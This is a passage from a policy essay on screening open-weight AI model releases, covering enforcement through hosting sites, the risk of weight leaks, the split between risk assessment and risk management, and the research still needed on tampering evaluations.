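A developer in another country could ignore the screen, but the regulator could still require local hosting sites to remove unscreened models and, as McKernon and colleagues propose, require businesses to use only registered ones. These measures would mainly affect ordinary companies. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models without safeguards on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms. Licence terms are even weaker. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

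Suppose 70 of the 100 releases that merit concern come from developers within the regulator's reach, and the two tiers catch 81% of those. The screen would stop about 57, and the other 43 would reach the public. That could still prevent many cases of a harm such as sexual deepfakes. It would give much less protection against a catastrophe that needs only one capable model, although it could delay the first such model while governments prepared. An agreement between the main producing countries to accept one another's test results would help, and would also spare developers from repeating the same tests in each country.

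Compressed copies are a more practical place to apply controls, because only three accounts are responsible for 52% of them, according to 10a Labs. If hosting sites required large repackagers to attach the parent model's dossier to each copy, reviewers could trace many more variants. A repackager could open a new account to avoid scrutiny, but would lose the existing account's audience.

In the decision table, gated access means access through the developer's servers, mainly because shared weights can leak. Suppose a company instead gave the weights to 50 partners, each with an independent 1% chance per year of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 40%, compared with 5% for five partners. A company that wants to share weights widely should therefore have to meet the limit for public release.

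Casper and colleagues discuss two compromises. A developer could give users most of a model and keep some layers on a server, or tie the weights to particular secure hardware. Attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and the secure hardware may be too expensive for many users. Neither method is ready to replace hosting for a dangerous model.

### Who measures and who decides

The American Red Book of 1983 advised regulators to separate risk assessment from risk management. In an AI screen, technical staff would report the test results, their error ranges and the assumptions behind them, but would not recommend whether to allow a release. A separate body, answerable to the public, would set the limits, weigh the benefits and give written reasons for each decision.

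In the example of the near-frontier model, scientists can establish that novices complete 48% of the steps, give or take 4 points. But they can't determine whether 50% is acceptable or whether the regulator should use the top of the range, because those choices depend on how much danger people will tolerate in return for an open model. If one office both took the measurement and made those choices, it could be tempted to adjust the measurement to suit the decision it wanted.

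*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* gives a recent American example of the separation breaking down. The EPA's deputy administrator told the agency to stop using assessments from a scientific programme that had judged the dangers of chemicals for nearly 40 years. The agency's policy offices would judge those dangers instead.

Officials could also weaken an AI screen by changing its assumptions. If they lowered the attacker's assumed budget from $1 million to $500, the near-frontier model's result would fall from 48% to 44%. With the same margin of error and the same 50% limit, the company could then publish at once. The regulator should therefore publish its standard assumptions and require a public explanation for any change to them.

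The separation cannot be complete, because choosing which harms to test is a judgment about what matters. Technical staff may focus on biological weapons while many people worry more about fake sexual images of their children. The public body should choose the harms, and the technical staff should say which of them they can measure.

Both bodies should also avoid treating a good result as proof of safety. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A decision to release would mean only that the tests had found no sufficient reason against it.

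### Research needed first

A standard tampering evaluation is the most urgent need, because most of the decisions depend on the harm result. Laboratories would have to agree on a small set of modifications that reliably shows what a determined group could do, then check that different teams get similar scores for the same model. Mougan and colleagues add that researchers should report how much each test costs and how informative it is, so that regulators can choose the cheapest adequate one.

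Regulators would then need to know how often the whole screen is wrong. Researchers could run it on models from past years without telling the reviewers which ones people had later misused. With about 100 misused models, they could estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about six points. They could find that many models misused to make deepfakes, but not that many misused to cause catastrophic harm, so the screen's error rate for catastrophic harms would remain largely a guess.

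Accumulation needs more basic research to establish which traits to look for and whether tests on a few standard student models can predict what unrelated future models will inherit. Until then, a regulator could record transfer ratios and publish them as warnings, but it would have weak grounds for holding back a release because of one. It could introduce the dossier and the first tier's questions much sooner, since these mostly rely on existing information and tests.
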